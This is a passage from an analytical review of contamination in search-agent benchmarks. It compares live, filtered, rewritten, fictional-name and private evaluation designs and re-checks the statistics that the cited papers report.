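A correlation of 0.74 is lower than 0.87 but still high. Three of the top four models on BrowseComp were also in the top four on LiveBrowseComp. Both correlations are also quite uncertain because they are based on only eleven models. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.2 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.74 and 0.5 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.87.

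DeepSeek v3.2 causes much of the difference. The squared rank differences in the table above sum to 50, which gives ρ = 1 − 300/1,320 = 0.77, slightly above the reported figure. DeepSeek v3.2 contributes 25 of the 50 because it rises from eleventh to sixth. Without it, the correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is 0.92, higher than the 0.86 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH for the same ten models.

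Removing DeepSeek v3.2 because it doesn't fit the pattern would be a poor way to prove that rankings carry over, but it does show that the opposite conclusion depends heavily on one model. There is also some reason to doubt that model's results. Its scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, 51.4% and 65.0%, are identical to the figures that Wang, Wang and colleagues took from developers' reports, so they may come from a different harness than its LiveBrowseComp score.

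The paper also reports Pearson's correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks. It falls from 0.79 between the two older sets to 0.53 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. The second correlation is again slightly higher when calculated from the published scores, at 0.58, and rises to 0.81 without DeepSeek v3.2.

Individual models' relative scores can still change considerably. GLM 5.1 was fourth on BrowseComp, one point ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finished six points behind it on LiveBrowseComp. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, so the order of the top four models on LiveBrowseComp is uncertain. The evidence suggests that BrowseComp is a reasonable guide to which models are strong on new questions but doesn't reliably rank models with similar scores.

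### Later scores

In October 2026, Pang and colleagues published more LiveBrowseComp scores in their *Glasseek* paper. They used their harness to test four models on both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 41.1% | 24.9 |
| Glasseeker-9B | 61.6% | 31.3% | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.0% | 29.3% | 22.7 |
| Glasseeker-4B | 49.0% | 21.2% | 27.8 |

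These comparisons are better controlled than most because both columns use the same harness. The drop also appears in small models. Models of Glasseeker-9B's size can store relatively few obscure facts, so its 30-point drop is hard to attribute mainly to remembered answers. Its developers trained it on artificial questions with several indirect clues, much like BrowseComp's, and skill at answering those may transfer poorly to questions about recent events. New pages may also be harder to find.

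DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 48.1% in this harness, about ten points more than in the original LiveBrowseComp tests. The new harness condenses long search histories and lets the model delegate work to helpers, whereas the original left the history unmanaged by design. The difference in score is about two thirds of the gap between the best and worst of the eleven models originally tested.

The highest LiveBrowseComp score in the *Glasseek* paper is Gemini 3 Pro's 51.0%, which Pang and colleagues took from another report. Their table doesn't include the newest leaders on BrowseComp, such as Kimi K3, and those models' BrowseComp scores give little idea of how much lower they would score on new questions.

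### Expiry

Questions written from new facts can stop being new to models once developers train them on later data. For example, Qwen2.5-14B answered 20.9% of the 2021 LiveSearchBench batch without search, compared with 7.0% of the 2025 batch. The facts were obscure and the model was fairly small, so a larger model would probably remember more.

The 90-day window protects the questions only if the model's training data ends more than 90 days before the test. If a developer collected data until 60 days before the test, an event from 80 days before it could be in the training set. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore has it backwards when it defends the window as longer than the usual delay in collecting training data. The window was evidently short enough for the models in the paper, given their closed-book scores, but a model trained on data up to the summer of 2026 could have learned about the film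 from March.

Developers could slow this down by keeping the questions private, but LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp are on Hugging Face, and Zhang and colleagues publish their datasets too. Agents can find these copies during a test, and later models can train on them. Anyone who runs these benchmarks therefore still needs blocklists, transcript checks, and a closed-book test for each new model.

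The alternative is to replace the questions regularly. Zhang and colleagues promise quarterly updates, with human-checked sets for at least two years if there is enough interest. Wang, Wang and colleagues plan annual updates, because new facts are scarce and the questions are expensive to produce. At each update, they will remove questions that most leading models can answer without tools. This rule keeps questions that only one model remembers, and those questions distort comparisons between models.

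### Comparing editions and paying for them

Replacing the questions makes it harder to measure progress. If one model scores 75% on the spring edition and another scores 80% on the autumn edition, the second model may be better or the autumn questions may be easier. With 200 questions in each edition, chance alone could produce a difference of about eight points.

The best remedy is to run some older models on every new edition. If the first model scores 70% on the autumn questions, the second model leads by 10 points on the same questions, and the autumn edition is probably a little harder than the earlier one. This works only while the older model remains available with the same search tools, and companies regularly retire both. Keeping old editions, as LiveBrowseComp does, lets others repeat a test on the same questions, but the live web will have changed and newer models may have been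 trained on the answers.

Costs per question vary widely. A complete LiveNewsBench release, with about 1,100 questions for training and testing, cost around $700, or about $0.64 per question. EvoBrowseComp used about 40,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, which would come to $50 per question even at $1 an hour. LiveBrowseComp paid its workers about $9.60 an hour and kept a question only if three people each searched for at least 30 minutes without solving it. That check alone cost at least $14.40 for each question kept, not counting writing, other checks or rejected questions.

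The cheapest method also produced the easiest questions, and its automatic checks let through many that a person would reject. Zhang and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because six models ranked in the same order on all 340 questions as on the 200 that a person had approved. But the 200 are part of the 340, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. A better test would compare the models' ranking on the 200 with their ranking on the other 140.

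## Questions made or checked to be unknown to the model

To find out whether a model knows an answer, a closed-book test is more direct than relying on a recent date. Evaluators can then drop the questions the model answers correctly, or change the facts until its memory no longer helps. Both approaches work with old facts, so they don't depend on a steady supply of news.

### Dropping the questions a model already knows

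*RECON* (2026), a test of how well agents reason over long records, uses a typical closed-book filter. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried all 1,604 questions without the records, with instructions to abstain if they weren't confident. The filter removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models answered correctly.

Passing the filter shows only that these models failed on these attempts. Suppose each of the three models has a 30% chance of answering a question from memory. The chance that at least two succeed is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, so the question will probably stay in the benchmark. If one model had ten independent attempts and a single success were enough to drop the question, the question would survive less than 3% of the time. The instruction to abstain also lets through questions on which a model could make a good guess, which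 a search agent could then check.

Other models may be able to answer the questions that remain after filtering without search. On BrowseComp, *LiveBrowseComp* reports closed-book pass@4 of 20.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. If someone removed every question that DeepSeek answered, MiniMax would still answer at least 30% of the remaining questions (24.1 of 79.6 percentage points).

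The filter therefore puts the models that did the filtering at a disadvantage. For example, two models, A and B, might each answer 300 of 1,000 questions from memory, 150 of them in common, and half of the rest by searching. Both would score 65%. If the filter drops the 300 questions that A can answer from memory, A answers half of the remaining 700 by searching and scores 50%. B still answers 150 from memory and half of the other 550 by searching, so it scores 61%. The filter has created an 11-point gap between two models that search equally well. *RECON*'s rule could have a milder effect of this kind, because two of its three filtering models come from OpenAI. The rule drops a question that only those two can answer without searching, but keeps one that only Gemini can.

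Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar bias when they used each of 18 older models in turn to remove the easy examples from four language-understanding tests. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it had done the filtering itself, and the order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. This is only indirect evidence about closed-book filters, because their filter removed examples that simple classifiers could solve using a model's internal representations, rather than questions the model could answer from memory.

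Filtering also raises the share of questions with errors. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left a larger share of examples whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. A closed-book filter should have a similar effect, because it keeps a question with a wrong reference answer even when the model answers correctly. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers and the filter removes 400 of the others, the error rate rises from 5% to 8.3%.

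A filtered benchmark also becomes outdated as newer models learn to answer its questions without documents. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, whose questions were meant to be unanswerable without the text. Llama 3.3 70B later reached an F1 above 26 on them with no documents. Filtering with several unrelated models would reduce the bias, but it wouldn't keep the benchmark from becoming outdated.

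### Rewriting the documents so that memory is wrong

Fang and colleagues, whose closed-book measurements appeared earlier, built LastingBench to repair old questions instead of discarding them. It leaves the question alone and changes the documents, so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. For the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone, the procedure would go as follows:

1. **Flag the question.** The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes the three tests described earlier: no documents, a reworded question and a contradictory one. If any result suggests that it remembers "Malfunkshun", the question needs repair.
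2. **Find the evidence.** The model answers a reworded question from the documents and quotes the sentences behind each step. A program uses the question, answer and reasoning together as a search query, and retrieves the most similar passages. If the model can't answer from those passages alone, the program searches again.
3. **Write a false version.** A model proposes a plausible wrong answer, such as Green River, another Seattle band. It then edits the evidence just enough to support it, so "Wood had sung in Malfunkshun" becomes "Wood had sung in Green River".
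4. **Choose a version.** The program generates several rewrites, selects one with a perplexity score, and puts it back among the other documents.

The correct answer is now "Green River", and a model that answers "Malfunkshun" gets no credit.

The score in the last step is

PPL(q) − PPL(q | rewritten passage),

where PPL(q) is the perplexity of the question. Fang and colleagues choose the rewrite with the highest score, which they take to contradict the model's knowledge most strongly. The formula as printed seems to do something else. A high score means that the passage made the question less surprising, as a relevant passage normally would. A passage that clashed with the model's knowledge would be more likely to raise the perplexity and lower the score.

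DeepSeek-R1 flagged 71% of the HotpotQA questions. After the rewriting, GPT-4o's exact-match score with documents fell from 69% to 45%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 72% to 42%. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler version that replaced the answer with a random alternative. Across the ten models in that comparison, average accuracy was 60% on the original questions, 45% with random alternatives and 41% with the full method. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the answer, not from the more elaborate rewriting.

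Memory is one likely cause of the drop, but the procedure could also have damaged some questions. It rewrites only the passages it retrieves. If another document still mentions Wood's years in Malfunkshun, it contradicts the rewritten passages, and neither answer is clearly right. Rewriting can also make a question easier. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23% to 33%, perhaps because the edited sentences supported the new answer more directly than the originals had supported the old one.

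It is also debatable whether a model should accept the false version. In Fang and colleagues' example, "Dubai" becomes "Mars", and a sensible assistant might well distrust such a document. A low score on rewritten documents can mean either that a model ignored the evidence or that it recognized a falsehood.

### Keeping the reasoning and replacing the names

Invented names avoid this conflict because a model has no prior beliefs about, for example, a band that doesn't exist. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SeedRG, a method that turns an existing question and its documents into a fictional pair with the same reasoning structure.

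GPT-4o-mini first turns the question into a graph. For the Mother Love Bone question, the graph runs from the band to the member who died, and from him to his earlier band. The model then invents a replacement of the same type for each name, such as a fictional band for a real one. The program substitutes the new names in the question, the answer and the documents.

The program runs two checks on each new item. It extracts the graph again and rejects the item if the structure has changed. It also gives a model the new question three times without documents, and rejects the item if any response contains the answer. After a rejection, it tries other names. In one published example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer became one about "Mellow Vibes Harmony". The answer changed from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh", and the model answered "Unknown"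 without documents.

The table shows percent accuracy on the original questions and then on SeedRG's versions. QASC is a set of multiple-choice science questions. The gap is the difference between accuracy with the right documents and accuracy without any documents.

| Benchmark | Model | No documents | Right documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 50.0 → 1.4 | 83.8 → 43.2 | 33.8 → 41.8 |
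| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 → 13.5 | 93.2 → 73.0 | 47.3 → 59.5 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 → 4.1 | 81.1 → 51.4 | 50.0 → 47.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5 | 62.9 → 11.4 | 82.9 → 57.1 | 20.0 → 45.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6 → 12.9 | 92.9 → 78.6 | 54.3 → 65.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 → 5.7 | 81.4 → 57.1 | 41.4 → 51.4 |
| QASC | GPT-5 | 75.0 → 14.0 | 93.0 → 85.0 | 18.0 → 71.0 |
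| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 → 17.0 | 99.0 → 86.0 | 17.0 → 69.0 |
| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 → 16.0 | 98.0 → 92.0 | 21.0 → 76.0 |

Closed-book accuracy fell sharply in every row. Liu and colleagues give the range on the original questions as 31% to 78%, although their table reaches 82%. They also report that SeedRG cuts leakage by at least 78%, but for Claude the reduction was 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Each set has only 70 to 100 questions. Of the 74 new HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 answered one correctly (1.4%) and Claude answered ten (13.5%). Claude can't have remembered facts about invented people, so it presumably guessed, which is easy when a question offers two options.

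The gap grew in eight of the nine rows, so the right documents usually matter more in the new versions. For comparison, the team asked a model to write new questions from scratch and told it to avoid anything answerable from memory. The model still wrote questions about famous subjects, such as the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, and closed-book accuracy on its questions ranged from 18% to 53%.

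The claim that SeedRG preserves difficulty is much weaker. Given the right documents, GPT-5 correctly answered 83.8% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43.2% of the new ones. Part of this drop is because GPT-5 could answer half of the original questions from memory. To reach 83.8%, it must have answered about 68% of the other half from the documents. If the new questions were equally hard to read and reason about, it should have scored around 68% on them too, so memory doesn't explain the remaining 24 points.

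The more likely explanation is that SeedRG's substitutions garbled some of the documents or made the expected answers harder to match. Unfamiliar names are probably not the cause. Gu and colleagues wrote two sets of documents that were identical except that one used real names and the other invented ones (Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent). Given the right documents along with some distractors, models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones.

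Liu and colleagues also argue that SeedRG reveals differences between retrieval systems that don't show up on the old benchmarks. With GPT-5 on HotpotQA, four systems scored within 3 points of each other on the original questions but up to 18 points apart on the new ones. On 2WikiMultihopQA, however, the gaps were wider on the original questions than on the new ones for all three models. The best-known result, that HippoRAG beats OGRAG and GraphRAG, was already visible in the original scores on both benchmarks.

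SeedRG's most practical advantage is that anyone can generate a new version once models have learned the old one. The team generated four new versions for 2WikiMultihopQA and got similar results with each.

### Invented facts need a closed collection

Benchmarks with altered facts do not work on the live web. An agent that looks up Andrew Wood will find Malfunkshun, which counts as wrong in the rewritten benchmark, and one that looks up Mellow Vibes Harmony will find nothing useful. The evaluator therefore must supply the documents and the search tool, as with the fixed collections described earlier. Wang and colleagues recommend a closed environment for all agents, so that they differ only in the underlying model or its reasoning.

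The simplest fictional worlds are generated from rules. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which uses such worlds for training, generates articles about fictional people from templates and asks questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" A program can compute every answer exactly, but the articles are much more uniform than web pages.

In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 rewrite a sample of questions from seven benchmarks so that they were about invented subjects. "Taylor Swift", for example, became "Lila Starling". GPT-5 also wrote an encyclopedia-style article for each invented subject, and the researchers added these articles to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.1% of the questions correctly without searching, and the best agent answered 6.1% correctly.

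Li and colleagues report that their agent scored 5.9% with a model less than half the size, almost the same as with the larger model, and conclude that the test isolates reasoning from stored knowledge. Scores this close to zero can't support that conclusion, because large and small models will also score similarly on a test that nearly every system fails. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy with the right articles supplied, which would show whether the questions are answerable.

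In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) keep real names but invent future events for them. A language model acts as the search engine and writes four news snippets for every query. At least one snippet contains the requested fact if the query asks for only one, but all four are noise if the query combines several requests. This forces agents to break a question into parts, but it penalizes queries that a real search engine might answer well.

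Fictional worlds also remove background knowledge that helps with legitimate searching. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage as

KA = P(real names) − P(invented names),

where P is the model's performance on otherwise identical tasks. Without documents, F1 was about 20 with real names and nearly 0 with invented ones, so KA was about 20 points. A single round of retrieval didn't shrink it. For GPT-5-mini, the advantage grew by 4 points, partly because retrieval itself worked less well with invented names. Alternating between retrieval and reasoning cut it by 5 points for GPT-5-mini and 10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

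Knowing about Seattle's music scene helps an agent search for an obscure Seattle band. An agent has no such background knowledge of a fictional world, so its score there may understate how well it would do on real questions whose answers it doesn't know. Some agents also handle unfamiliar names badly. In an example from *SearchGym* (2026), which also tests agents in a fictional world, two agents gave up early and guessed generic answers such as "English".

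### Questions kept private

An evaluator can also keep the questions secret without changing the facts they test. Models may still know those facts, so a private test also needs a closed-book check.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) has four tests of factual accuracy, one of which requires the model to use a search tool. Google researchers built the tests, and they publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, runs every evaluation. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro led the search test with 83.8%, followed by GPT-5 with 77.7% and Grok 4 with 75.3%.

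Each search score is an average over the public and private questions. Separate scores would be more useful because, if the two halves are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public half has probably benefited from leakage.

Keeping questions private makes errors harder to find. Outsiders have corrected public benchmarks, as the GitHub user did with BrowseComp's misspelled answer, but they can't correct private questions or check whether those questions happen to suit one developer's models. Google wrote the FACTS test, owns the platform that runs it and makes the model in first place, though nothing suggests that the questions favor Gemini. An independent auditor with access to the private questions could determine whether they do without publishing them.

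The private questions don't stay entirely secret. Cheng and colleagues tested commercial models on them through the developers' online services, so each developer's servers received the text. The reference answers stayed with the evaluator, but a developer that kept the questions could work out many of the answers. The developer's terms and any agreement with the evaluator determine whether it may store the questions or train on them. A search agent can also expose a question to the search service, particularly if it pastes the whole question into a query.

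An evaluator can avoid both kinds of exposure by running a downloadable model on its own computers with a saved document collection. Most of the leading commercial models can't be tested this way because they are available only through their developers' services. For those models, the evaluator could use each batch of private questions for a limited time and then publish it. Outsiders could check the published questions for errors, but only after the scores had come out.
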